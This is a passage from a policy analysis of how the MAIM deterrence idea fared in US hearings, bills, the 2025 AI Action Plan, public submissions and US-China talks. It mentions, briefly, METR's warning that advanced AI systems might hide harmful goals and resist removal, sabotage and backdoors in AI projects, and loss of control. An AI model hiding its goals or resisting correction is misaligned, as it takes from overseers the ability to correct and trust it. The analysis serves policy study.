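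Beall's forecast was nonetheless very similar to the paper's. He expected cyberattacks that corrupt training runs, assassinations of leading scientists and possibly a war over Taiwan's chip factories. He thought some governments might threaten to release an uncontrolled AI as a doomsday weapon. He said he did not want any of this to happen, but that it was "sort of obvious" that it would if present trends continued.

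One of his reasons, absent from Hendrycks's usual account, is that some people in the AI industry have discussed a "pivotal act", in which the first developer of AGI uses it to disable everyone else's projects. MAIM is mainly about laggards attacking the leader. If governments thought the leader was planning a pivotal act, they would expect it to attack whether or not they struck first, so waiting would look even more dangerous.

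Beall wanted to deter attacks on AI projects, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of attack to deter the projects themselves. He urged the United States and Britain to prepare for special forces raids, hypersonic missiles, hacking and attempts on researchers' lives. He also wanted faster work on Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield. He accepted the forecast of sabotage but rejected the advice to leave projects exposed to it. Wildeford and Delaney had outlined a similar policy.

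Beall also called for a "grand bargain" with China and a treaty on AGI, which they had not included in their alternative. His reason was that neither country knew how to build advanced systems it could reliably steer. He compared the proposal to the superpowers stepping back from nuclear annihilation in the Cold War. At the June hearing he suggested a "narrow dialogue" if uncontrollable AI seemed imminent, and said that any guardrails would need to be verifiable.

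Beall's defences are in some tension with his bargain. China might reasonably see a missile shield over American data centres as protection for a project that it most wants to be able to stop. Beall responded to this problem by pairing the defences with a message that America would compete hard but not start a war, and was willing to negotiate. Like Mazarr's later proposal, this works only if China believes the reassurance.

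### The Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China, recommended that lawmakers fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. This was the plan that the MAIM paper opposed most directly.

Members at the June hearing still compared AI approvingly to the Manhattan Project. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said the country should pursue AI dominance "with the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project". He said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else. Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, called AI "the Manhattan Project of our generation", according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party transcript.

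The MAIM paper shares Torres's premise, and *The Manhattan Trap* starts from it. Both papers concluded that a race would invite attack, whereas Torres took the premise as a reason to go faster.

He did ask Clark whether the comparison was false. Clark said it was partly wrong because private companies, not the government, had developed the most advanced AI. He thought the wartime project had been right to keep essential resources at home, and he wanted the most powerful systems built in the United States "under the full U.S. security umbrella". Neither Clark nor Torres discussed how China might react, the objection that had made headlines in March.

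Beall also raised the possibility of a "Manhattan-scale project", for a different reason. He worried that a private company might gain enough power through AGI to threaten the constitutional order. In that case, he said, the government might have to nationalise the work, perhaps with allies buying a share. A project that allies could join might look less like a bid for sole American control, but China would still be outside it, so the danger of sabotage he described in the same talk would probably remain.

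### The bills

Members used the June hearing to promote several bills. These are best compared by whom they would restrain and whether the reason for the restraint relates to attacks by rivals.

| Measure | What it would do | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require location checks on advanced AI chips and make companies report diversion | Smuggling to China |
| Remote Access Security Act | Stop Chinese users from renting restricted chips through cloud services | A gap in export controls |
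| No Adversarial AI Act | Bar federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian AI models | Security of American data |
| AGI Safety Act (in preparation) | Require AGI to follow human values and the laws that apply to people | Harm and loss of control |
| AI PLAN Act | Set a strategy for the government's use of AI | Agencies working separately |
| Moratorium on state AI laws | Keep states from regulating AI | Speed, and conflicting state rules |

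The Chip Security Act is the bill closest to the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, who also want governments to know where advanced chips are. John Moolenaar of Michigan, the committee's chairman, introduced it with other members. He defended it by citing chip smuggling and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Beall supported him with an estimate from CNAS and IAPS that smugglers had taken about 100,000 advanced chips, worth some $2 billion, into China in one year.

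The act resembles Hendrycks's proposal more in its measure than in its purpose, as does the White House's later interest in location checks. Hendrycks wanted chip controls aimed mainly at terrorists and rogue states, whereas Moolenaar wanted to keep the chips from China. The act would restrain chip companies and their customers, but it would not limit what American AI developers could train.

The Remote Access Security Act, introduced in the previous Congress, has the same purpose. Beall told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that Chinese developers could still use restricted chips by renting them over the internet. Closing that gap would slow a rival without attacking it. Supporters of MAIM might welcome a slower Chinese project, but the usual argument for export controls, which Clark made several times, is that they help America stay ahead.

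The AGI Safety Act is the only measure on the list that would directly restrain American developers of the most advanced AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, showed a clip from *The Matrix* in which humans fight a machine army, then said he was working on the bill. He argued that nobody should release an AGI, American or Chinese, until people knew it was safe. His reasons were domestic safety and human control, which AI safety researchers have raised as concerns for years. He did not suggest that an unsafe American project might provoke an attack.

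Ro Khanna of California asked whether some high-risk AI should face compulsory outside checks. Clark thought it was too early because government and industry had not yet agreed on the tests, though he wanted them ready within a year. Beall wanted Congress to set up a classified programme to test AI for loss of control and for use as weapons. Either kind of testing could produce information that rivals would want. But secret results do little to reassure Beijing, and "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that introduced MAIM, calls for inspections that let each side check the other.

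A bill influenced by MAIM might fund research on verifying another country's AI projects, encourage companies to build data centres in remote places, or limit federal support for any project that looked like an attempt to gain sole control. None of the six measures in the table does any of these things. Beall's suggestion of verified guardrails on superintelligence comes closest, but he offered it as a subject for talks, not as a bill.

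Competition with China served mostly as an argument against restraining American developers. Members were debating a moratorium on state AI regulation, and Moulton expected a vote that week. Darin LaHood of Illinois asked whether the country could win against China without one. Beall thought that thousands of separate state laws would slow companies down, though he also wanted federal safeguards. At the April hearing, Wang had asked for one national standard for similar reasons, and Jay Obernolte of California had said that 958 AI bills were pending in state legislatures.

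A member persuaded by MAIM could have voted either way, because the theory concerns countries' bids for sole control of superintelligence and does not determine which level of government should regulate companies. The witnesses disagreed about domestic questions. Clark wanted a federal law but said US states should keep the power to act until there was one, because a serious accident in an unregulated industry would lead to much harsher rules later.

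## The 2025 AI Action Plan and other US executive documents

On 23 July 2025, four weeks after the House China committee's hearing, the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*. Trump had called for a plan in a January executive order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Three officials signed the introduction: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser.

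By the time the White House published the plan, officials had had more than four months to consider the argument for MAIM. Hendrycks had presented it in the Eisenhower building in March, and an organisation close to him had sent the White House recommendations based on it. The plan still does not mention MAIM or the names of the paper's authors. The words "superintelligence", "sabotage", "deterrence" and "malfunction" do not appear in it, and "stability" refers only to the electricity grid. The plan also omits the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025) criticised this omission a week later, but its concern was how hard it will be to see inside more capable systems, not the risk of war.

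### Measures in common

The table sets the paper's main recommendations beside the plan. The last column gives an older origin for each measure that the two share.

| Recommendation in the paper | What the plan has | Match | Older origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make escalation steps known | Nothing | None | |
| Let rivals inspect each other's projects | Nothing | None | |
| Build data centres far from cities | Federal land for data centres, to speed up building | None | |
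| Be able to hack rivals' data centres | Nothing | None | |
| Watch rivals' AI projects | "intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" | Shared measure | Ordinary spying on weapons programmes |
| Track chips and control exports | "location verification features" and wider export controls | Shared measure | IAPS and CNAS, 2024 |
| Secure model weights | Help for developers against hackers and "insider threats" | Shared measure | RAND, 2024 |
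| Test for biological and cyber risks | Government testing of the most advanced models | Shared measure | President Biden's executive order, 2023 |
| Make chips at home | "bring semiconductor manufacturing back to U.S. soil" | Shared measure | CHIPS Act, 2022 |

Five of the paper's nine recommendations match measures in the US executive documents, but the overlap is limited to the measures themselves. The other four are all from the paper's section on deterrence. Officials could have proposed the nonproliferation and competitiveness measures without having heard of MAIM, because each had supporters in Washington before March 2025.

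Intelligence gathering is the only one of these matches that MAIM itself requires. The plan asks the intelligence agencies to work with the Energy Department, the National Security Council and others to collect and share information on foreign AI projects "that may have national security implications". But this instruction appears in a section about getting Americans to use AI, just after one to compare how quickly American and foreign security services are adopting it. The White House does not say how it would use the information, which it may want only to find out whether China is catching up.

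Besides location checks on chips, the plan calls for new controls on the component systems inside chip-making machines, which the United States and its allies had mostly left uncontrolled. It also calls for tariffs on allies that sell China what American firms may not. The White House argues that America should deny advanced computing to "foreign adversaries" because it makes "novel military capabilities" possible, a broader target than that of the paper's controls.

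The security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI, which a thief could copy) is the only subject on which the plan both agrees and disagrees with the paper. Both recommend that AI companies guard against disloyal employees. But the plan also calls for technical standards for data centres that can withstand attacks by "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". Hendrycks had advised AI companies to treat that level of protection as a lower priority.

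The standards conflict with MAIM less than they appear to, because they apply to sites where the armed forces and intelligence agencies run AI on secret data, while MAIM mostly concerns sites where companies train new systems. If those companies later adopted the same standards, the plan would have helped to weaken MAIM. The White House cites the sensitivity of the data as its reason, and nothing in the plan's section on the standards suggests that officials considered how China might view a well-protected project.

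The plan would require institutions with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and the government would enforce this instead of relying on promises. Suppliers would also share data about suspicious customers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would test whether advanced models can help with weapons and cyberattacks. The White House expects American models to show what capabilities adversaries will soon have. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably welcome these measures, but the Biden order that Trump revoked on his first day had also covered model testing and DNA screening.

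The recommendation on where to build is the one most easily mistaken for a MAIM proposal. The plan calls for agencies with large landholdings to find sites for data centres and power plants. Much federal land is remote, so following the plan could put some data centres where Hendrycks and colleagues want them. But the recommendation's stated aim is to get around slow permits. It is compatible with MAIM, but it isn't evidence that anyone in the White House was thinking about foreign attacks.

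The plan also calls for the Pentagon to sign agreements giving it priority use of commercial computing "during a significant conflict", which may work against the paper's purpose. If the armed forces come to rely on commercial data centres in wartime, an enemy will have an ordinary military reason to attack them. A limited strike meant to stop one AI project would then be harder to distinguish from the start of a general war, a confusion that a known escalation ladder is supposed to prevent.

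### Two meanings of dominance

The plan opens with a quotation from Trump, who calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Hendrycks and colleagues use the same word in their abstract, where an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" leads to sabotage. The shared wording makes the plan look like the kind of bid that the paper warns against.

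The plan probably uses "dominance" to mean something closer to the position of a software company whose products everybody uses than to a strategic monopoly. Its introduction says that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan would have the government sell American chips, models and software as a package to any country willing to join "America's AI alliance". It also encourages developers to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, but leaves the decision to them.

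A government seeking sole control of superintelligence would be unlikely to encourage companies to give models away, because Chinese laboratories can download them as easily as anyone else. But open release fits badly with the nonproliferation part of the paper, because terrorists can download the models too and nobody can take them back.

The plan also does not propose a Manhattan Project for AI, which the congressional commission had recommended. The White House instead wants "private-sector-led innovation", with federal agencies removing rules, making land available and buying the results. This is poor evidence that the idea of mutual assured AI malfunction influenced the plan, because an administration committed to deregulation had its own reasons to leave AI development to companies.

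Beijing may read the plan as a bid for an AI monopoly, and MAIM requires only that rivals believe a state is seeking one, whether or not it is. In the plan, Chinese officials would find a president promising unchallenged dominance, tighter limits on their chips, and an instruction to the armed forces to adopt AI "aggressively" to preserve American military preeminence. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, a summary for Lawfare, noted that the policy treats supremacy over China in AI as a foundation of national security. The plan promises the winner "economic and military benefits", while its web page, *AI Action Plan*, has "economic and security benefits". The difference may be only an editor's choice, but "military" is more likely to worry a foreign reader.

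The plan does not discuss how China might react to any of this. It compares the contest with the space race, which the United States won and in which no one attacked a launch site. If AI competition works the same way, the omission does no harm. The White House neither accepts nor disputes the paper's view that a race to superintelligence would be different.

### Whether the plan could have said more

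The paper and the plan can be read as more compatible than this suggests. The paper's competitiveness section calls for American chip factories, faster military adoption of AI and reliable supplies of drones. The plan covers all three, although for drones it only has the Commerce Department convene industry and government to identify supply problems. Schmidt himself had told Congress in April that it was crucial for America to "get there first". On this reading, the White House took up the parts of the strategy that suited a public document about industry and technology and left deterrence to others.

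If the United States had decided in 2025 to prepare cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, it would have been very unlikely to announce this in the Action Plan, because a government would not publish plans for covert sabotage. The plan is also meant for "near-term execution", according to its introduction, and *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, described it as focused more on immediate steps than on a long-term vision. Its writers may have left out superintelligence because they thought it was too far off, or because no agency had work to do on it that year.

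Secrecy explains the absence of preparations for cyberattacks, which are secret by nature, better than it explains the other three omissions. Advice to build data centres away from cities and research into ways of inspecting a rival's AI project are not inherently secret. Secrecy explains the missing escalation ladder least well, because Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make it known, and a threat cannot deter a country that has never heard of it. American officials could have explained the ladder to Chinese officials in private, but the United States has often made deterrent threats in published documents, including its nuclear posture reviews, so a public version would not have been unusual.

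No public document could count against the secrecy argument. It is a good reason not to treat the plan as a rejection of MAIM, but it gives no reason to think that anyone in the administration had adopted the idea.

### The submission that cited the paper

The White House asked the public for suggestions for the AI Action Plan in February 2025, and the consultation closed on 15 March. NITRD, the federal computing research programme that helped to run it, lists 10,068 responses. The expert version of *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared online only eight days before the deadline, so most respondents had little chance to use it.

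At least one organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, built its whole submission on the paper and told officials that the paper's three parts should be the foundation of American policy. The fund's summary, *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI*, lists its requests, so readers can check each one against the plan that came out four months later.

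| Request from the fund | Result in the plan |
|---|---|
| Strong export controls, better enforced | Included |
| Compulsory location checks on advanced chips | Agencies to "explore" location checks |
| Licensing and notification for controlled chips | Not included |
| AI Safety Institute possibly moved to export enforcement | Not included; the renamed institute tests models |
| More intelligence on foreign frontier AI | Included |
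| Offensive cyber capabilities to deter rivals | Not included |
| Stronger reporting duties for developers | Not included |
| More chip making at home | Included |
| Easier immigration for top AI researchers | Not included |
| Secure supplies of drones and robots | Talks with industry about supply problems |

The Action Plan includes three of the fund's requests intact and two in a weaker form. This administration would have included export controls and domestic chips in any plan it wrote. The request for intelligence is the most likely to have influenced the plan, since both texts use the word "frontier" for foreign AI and the fund's came first. The shared wording is weak evidence, though, because "frontier" is the usual word in Washington for the most advanced systems.

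How the fund presents deterrence may matter more than the score. According to its summary, the United States and its allies need to deter "strategic competitors" from destabilising AI projects, which turns the paper's warning to every state into a policy for stopping other countries. An official who read only the summary would have learned that America should be ready to disable Chinese projects, but not that China might do the same to an American one. Hendrycks and Schmidt's article in Time had a similar slant. This was a sensible way to approach an administration that wanted to win, but it omitted the part of the argument that would have required the administration to change course.

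### Other likely origins

Other submissions match the plan as closely, and sometimes more closely. In its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan*, dated 14 March 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) asked for a feasibility study of location checks based on signal delay and a pilot of a central chip registry. The plan's cautious promise to explore such checks is closer to a feasibility study than to the compulsory checks that the Action Fund wanted. IAPS also asked the intelligence agencies to help the Commerce Department find smugglers, and the plan includes almost the same measure. In support, IAPS cited its own report from April 2024 and one that CNAS had published that January, so these proposals date from well before the paper.

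On testing, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that promotes faster innovation, asked the government to build the capacity to evaluate "US and adversary models". The plan directs CAISI to assess "U.S. and adversary AI systems". This wording matches about as closely as the plan's wording on intelligence matches the Action Fund's, but IFP has no stake in MAIM.

The plan's attention to the security of AI companies may also have another origin, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". LawAI, a legal research institute, praised the plan's attention to the subject and recalled the essay's argument that the laboratories could not protect their weights or research secrets. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wanted the United States to reach superintelligence before China, and people who favour such a race have at least as much reason to want secure laboratories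 as people who fear one.

The large AI companies did not visibly help spread MAIM. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AI Action Plan Responses* summarised the submissions from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and found that all three echoed the administration's language about dominance. OpenAI gave the impression that losing to China was the greatest danger in AI, and avoided the term "AI safety". Anthropic told the government to prepare for something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in 2026 or 2027, which is close to what the paper means by superintelligence. It concluded that America should tighten chip controls and protect model weights from theft.

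The newsletter reports no mention of MAIM by any of the three companies. Hendrycks's own organisation publishes the newsletter, and the issue ends with a link to the paper, so the organisation had good reason to point out any mention. CSET wrote that the plan incorporates many of the respondents' recommendations. That is probably right, but so many respondents had asked for the same things that any single respondent's influence is harder to isolate.

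### A warning about sabotage

One submission came much closer to MAIM's reasoning than the plan did, though it didn't mention MAIM by name. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments in response to the OSTP's Request for Information* (2025) warned that rivals would have growing reasons to spy on and sabotage American AI projects as those projects got closer to automating AI research. The institute, a think tank in Oakland, California, thought automated AI research might arrive in late 2025 and quite likely in 2026.

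It also explained that once AI systems are improving AI systems, each advance feeds into the next, so a small hidden fault introduced at that stage would hold back all later progress. The Institute for Security and Technology thought even small-scale covert sabotage could add up to a "substantial setback", or end the United States' lead. If the institute is right, even a short delay from hacking might be enough at the critical moment.

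The institute's forecast resembles Hendrycks's, including the red line at automated research, but its advice is the opposite. It was leading an effort to prepare AI companies to adopt the highest security level on RAND's 2024 scale within one to three months of deciding to do so. That level is meant to withstand the best-equipped states. The institute also wanted the United States to keep options for "an overwhelming response" if an adversary crossed certain thresholds. Together these are roughly the policy Wildeford and Delaney sketched as an alternative to MAIM. The institute therefore meets only the first half of the test of shared reasoning. It expected progress towards automated research to attract sabotage, but did not conclude that the United States should hold back.

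IAPS expected the American AI industry to become a more attractive target as it improved and as export controls slowed China down. It listed sabotage among the things a hostile state might do with stolen access. To protect the industry, IAPS asked the government to treat AI and advanced computing as critical infrastructure, like dams and power plants, and to expand an existing intelligence research programme on secret tampering with AI systems.

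METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, raised the same threshold for a different reason in its *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025). It said the feedback loop of AI improving AI could be "very destabilizing", and that advanced systems might hide harmful goals and resist attempts to remove them. Its first request was also for better security and internal controls at the leading American companies.

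The White House adopted some of the measures these organisations wanted, but not their reasons for wanting them. In its *IST Statement on President Trump's AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders* (2025), published on 25 July, the Institute for Security and Technology said it was "heartened" to see many of its issues reflected in the new orders. Yet the plan never mentions AI systems carrying out AI research. It discusses AI that designs experiments in biology and chemistry, and it calls for investment in new approaches to AI that people would discover. At least two submissions had warned officials that automated research could upset the balance between states or the control of AI, although officials may not have read every warning among the more than 10,000 responses.

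MIRI's *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* had even less success with its main request, that the government coordinate with China on AI governance. The plan's only heading on Chinese diplomacy is about countering China's influence in international bodies.

### The threats that the plan recognises

The plan treats theft as the most serious threat to AI projects. Its introduction promises to stop malicious actors from misusing or stealing American technology, and the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CAISI are to help companies defend themselves against hackers and insiders. The plan treats misuse almost as seriously, mostly misuse for biological and other weapons and for attacks on computer networks.

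The plan discusses sabotage only in a limited sense. It warns about data poisoning, in which an attacker adds misleading examples to an AI's training data, and about inputs designed to make a system fail. These warnings concern systems already used in power grids, public services and the armed forces. The White House also wants to keep foreign adversaries' equipment out of data centres and the energy and telecommunications networks that support them. This would make it harder for China to disable an American project from the inside and so weaken one of the tools that MAIM relies on, but the stated worry is that foreign technology "could undermine U.S. AI dominance".

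The plan omits three dangers central to the paper. It does not mention that a rival might sabotage a training project to stop the United States from getting too far ahead, or that fear of American success could start a war. It also does not cover physical attacks on data centres, although Mahnken had told the House China committee a month earlier that data centres would be targets.

The plan's treatment of loss of control is closer to the paper's. Its section on research says that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, and it calls for the Pentagon's research agency to lead work on understanding and controlling AI. The White House's concern is narrower than the paper's: unpredictable systems are hard to use "where lives are at stake", so better control would let the armed forces use more AI.

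Together, the plan's defensive measures are closer to the resilience that RAND's researchers later proposed than to MAIM. The plan would set up a centre for sharing warnings across critical industries about threats to AI, and add AI failures to the government's standard procedures for handling cyber incidents. It does not propose hiding or dispersing AI projects, which Mazarr later suggested, and it offers China no promise of restraint.

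### Orders and officials

Trump signed three executive orders on the day the plan came out, on exporting American AI, speeding up permits for data centres, and keeping what the administration called "woke AI" out of government. CSET said they put some of the plan's recommendations into effect. None focuses on chip tracking, foreign intelligence or secure data centres, so the first measures to become orders were among those least connected to the paper.

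Neither the plan nor these orders limited what an American company could train. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a Georgetown database of AI laws and policies, classes the plan as applying mainly to the government and not to the private sector. The plan also does not provide for the restraint between states that MAIM relies on.

The officials responsible for the plan spoke about it in terms of victory. In the White House (2025) announcement, Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable" and said America must remain "the dominant force" in AI. Sacks spoke of putting American workers first and avoiding "Orwellian uses of AI". In February, Vice President Vance had told an international summit in Paris that heavy regulation would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies" in generations. He spoke a few weeks before the paper appeared, so he could not have been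 responding to it.

The officials did not address MAIM in these remarks, but a launch announcement is an unlikely place to discuss a theory of deterrence. The joint introduction by Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio is better evidence of their views, because they could describe the contest however they liked. They presented it as a race that was "America's to win" and did not suggest that winning could be dangerous.

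### After July 2025

The plan appeared before most of the published analysis of MAIM, including Hendrycks and Khoja's fuller defence of it that September, so it is a poor guide to what officials thought afterwards. The comparison supports no conclusion about the December 2025 National Security Strategy, the defence and cyber strategies of 2026, the June 2026 executive order on early access to models or the September 2026 advisory on distillation. Each would need a separate full-text search.

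Covering a related subject would not show that any of these documents uses MAIM's reasoning. Distillation means copying a model by training another on its answers, so an advisory on it would concern something close to theft, whatever its writers thought about sabotage. An order giving officials early access to American models could serve many purposes, from catching dangerous abilities to helping the armed forces. The defence and cyber strategies are more likely to contain MAIM's reasoning, because they cover attacks on foreign computer networks and the protection of American ones. Even there, a threat to retaliate against anyone who attacked American AI projects would be closer to Wildeford and Delaney's alternative than to MAIM.

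## China, other governments and international talks

MAIM works only if rivals understand the threat they pose to each other, so its reception abroad is evidence of whether the proposal can work, as well as of its influence. Hendrycks and colleagues write that it requires states only to "collectively recognize their strategic situation", but they also write that each side's readiness to disable the other's projects "must be common knowledge". The second condition is stricter, because Washington and Beijing must each know about the threat, know that the other knows, and so on. It would not be met if only Americans discussed the idea.

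Chinese officials could meet the condition without having read the paper or using its terms, because they might work out the same logic themselves. They might already have done so in private, but their conclusion would deter Washington only if Washington learned of it. Beijing's public silence is fairly weak evidence that nobody there has had the idea, and somewhat stronger evidence that the standoff is not yet common knowledge.

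### Chinese responses

One English-language search for Chinese comment on *Superintelligence Strategy* found no one who mentions it by name. The search was not repeated in Chinese, the language most such comment would be in, so the result is weak evidence of what Chinese specialists know. A proper search would use the authors' names, since "malfunction" could be translated in several ways. It could start with Concordia AI and ChinaTalk, which translate and analyse Chinese writing on AI.

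The Chinese statement closest to the paper's reasoning came from Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a think tank. "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance," he told a conference in Malaysia, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). MAIM likewise assumes that states will not let a rival dominate AI, but it expects them to use sabotage. Gao had competition in mind and thought Chinese open-source models would help to break an American lead. The report mentions no comment from him about sabotage. Its headline presented his remark as a warning from China itself to the United States, which overstates his authority.

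Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, came close to voicing the fear that a rival will lose control of its AI, which is part of the case for mutual assured AI malfunction. "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe," he said at an event in the US Capitol in April 2026, according to *MAD problem* (2026), a magazine article on AI diplomacy. On that view, an accident in an American laboratory would endanger China too. Xue suggested international regulation, and perhaps slower development everywhere.

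A more senior official, the state security minister Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI in September 2026 in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The essay was not a response to the American debate, though it could easily be mistaken for one. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reported that Chen listed six risks, beginning with the risk to the Communist Party's political security. Chen also named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but he did not accuse anyone of using them against China.

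Chen fears that other countries will use AI to attack Chinese infrastructure. MAIM is about attacks on AI projects, and a state could fear either kind of attack without fearing the other. Chen also complained of American technology controls and monopolistic practices, but he was objecting to export limits and closed models, which is a very different kind of monopoly from the strategic monopoly in the paper.

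Chen also did not treat the risks as a reason for China to hold back on AI. In Cowhig's English translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), he calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and says China should treat it as a strategic industry. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) presented the essay as a call for better risk control within China. Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026) reported it alongside China's refusal to slow AI development.

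In April Chen had written about military AI in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal. MLex, in *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026), interpreted the editorial as a sign that Beijing thinks AI could reshape the balance of power. This is a premise of MAIM, but strategists in many countries also hold it. By September 2024, Chinese defence experts were already worried that AI would make military crises harder to control (Bresnick, *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, 2024), so that concern cannot have come from the MAIM paper, which was published the following March.

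Chen's ministry runs China's foreign intelligence and would probably be involved if China planned to sabotage American AI projects. Chen would be unlikely to announce such a plan in a journal article, but Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to make their readiness to sabotage known, and an essay on AI and national security would have been a natural place to hint at it.

#### Superintelligence in Chinese debate

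MAIM also assumes that governments take superintelligence seriously. The evidence that China does is mixed and was changing quickly in late 2026. In November, an article in the journal *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), quotes the China specialist Matt Sheehan calling this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

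The same post describes Chinese developers talking openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu, a leading AI company, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". Hendrycks's red line was fully automated AI research. A company that thought it was approaching a line that might bring an American attack would have good reason to keep quiet. These remarks suggest that the line is not common knowledge among Chinese developers, though they could also be ordinary marketing.

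Others in China doubt that the race is worth winning. According to the introduction to an English version of his essay *China's AI Strategy*, the scholar Di Dongsheng expects America's "AI bubble" to burst, and Chinese leaders have so far seemed to favour practical uses of AI over an expensive bet on superintelligence. If China's government expects American spending on superintelligence to be wasted, it has no reason to bomb American data centres.

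#### Accidents that look like attacks

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, gave the fullest Chinese account of how AI could lead to a crisis. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) does not name MAIM or the paper that proposed it. Xiao worries that an AI system will fail, causing a false warning or an unintended cyberattack, and that the other country will mistake the failure for a deliberate act. Governments might have little time to tell the difference before retaliating.

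MAIM would make this problem worse. A saboteur who wants to deny responsibility will try to make the damage look like an accident. Once both governments expect that, each has reason to suspect the other whenever a training run fails. To show how far suspicion had already gone, Xiao notes that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model.

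Xiao suggests that the two governments name emergency contact points, agree on categories of critical infrastructure to protect, and consider voluntary lists of AI-enabled cyber activities that neither side will accept. Contact points would suit MAIM, whose proponents also want to prevent misreadings. Protecting infrastructure might conflict with MAIM, because an agreement that covered data centres or the power stations that supply them would amount to a promise not to carry out the threat on which MAIM relies. Xiao does not say whether the protected categories should include these sites.

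Chinese and American experts agree most readily about the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals. In March 2026, after discussions in Munich with the Brookings Institution and a conflict-mediation group, Xiao's centre published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a collection on the misuse of AI by non-state actors. In April, Chinese and Western scientists met in London and signed a statement warning that within a year, groups with little technical skill could have some of the hacking abilities of a state (Tsinghua AIR, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤*, 2026). The collection and the statement overlap with the nonproliferation part of the paper that proposed MAIM, not with MAIM itself.

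### What Washington and Beijing discussed

The first official talks on AI between the United States and China took place in Geneva in May 2024, ten months before the paper was published, and went badly. *MAD problem* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that the United States sent senior security officials and technical experts, while China sent political officials who refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its controls on advanced chips. Xiao writes that more than two years have passed without another official dialogue, although the countries' leaders discussed AI when they met.

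| Date | Meeting | Reported result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials, Geneva | No agreement; dispute over chip controls |
| Late 2024 | Biden and Xi | Humans, not AI, to control nuclear weapons |
| October 2025 | Trump and Xi, Busan | A promise to "work together" |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi, Beijing | Agreement to start an official dialogue |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi, Washington | Further talks in November and a communication channel |
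| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | "Minimum guardrails", with no detail |

None of these results concerns attacks on data centres or the inspection of AI projects. They deal with escalation only indirectly, through promises about who controls weapons. After the Shenzhen meeting, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. Such promises are meant to stop a machine from starting a war, but they don't cover the danger in MAIM, which is that people will start one deliberately because they fear what a rival's AI is about to become.

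The public record may be incomplete, because neither government would be likely to publicise talks about bombing the other's data centres. Xiao wrote in early September that Beijing had not published an agenda for the new dialogue, and jacquesthibs found China's official account of the Shenzhen meeting short and uninformative.

The 2026 meetings still produced more than the earlier ones. Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing* that Trump and Xi signed nothing on guardrails in May. In September, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, held talks in New York on trade, AI and critical minerals to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington (ChinaTechNews, *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit*, 2026). The two sides then agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've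 Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

The communication channel they agreed on is the result closest to anything in the paper. Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that nobody had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel could help a government show that an incident was accidental. But neither side would learn from it what the other was prepared to attack, or at what point, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues mean by making the escalation ladder known.

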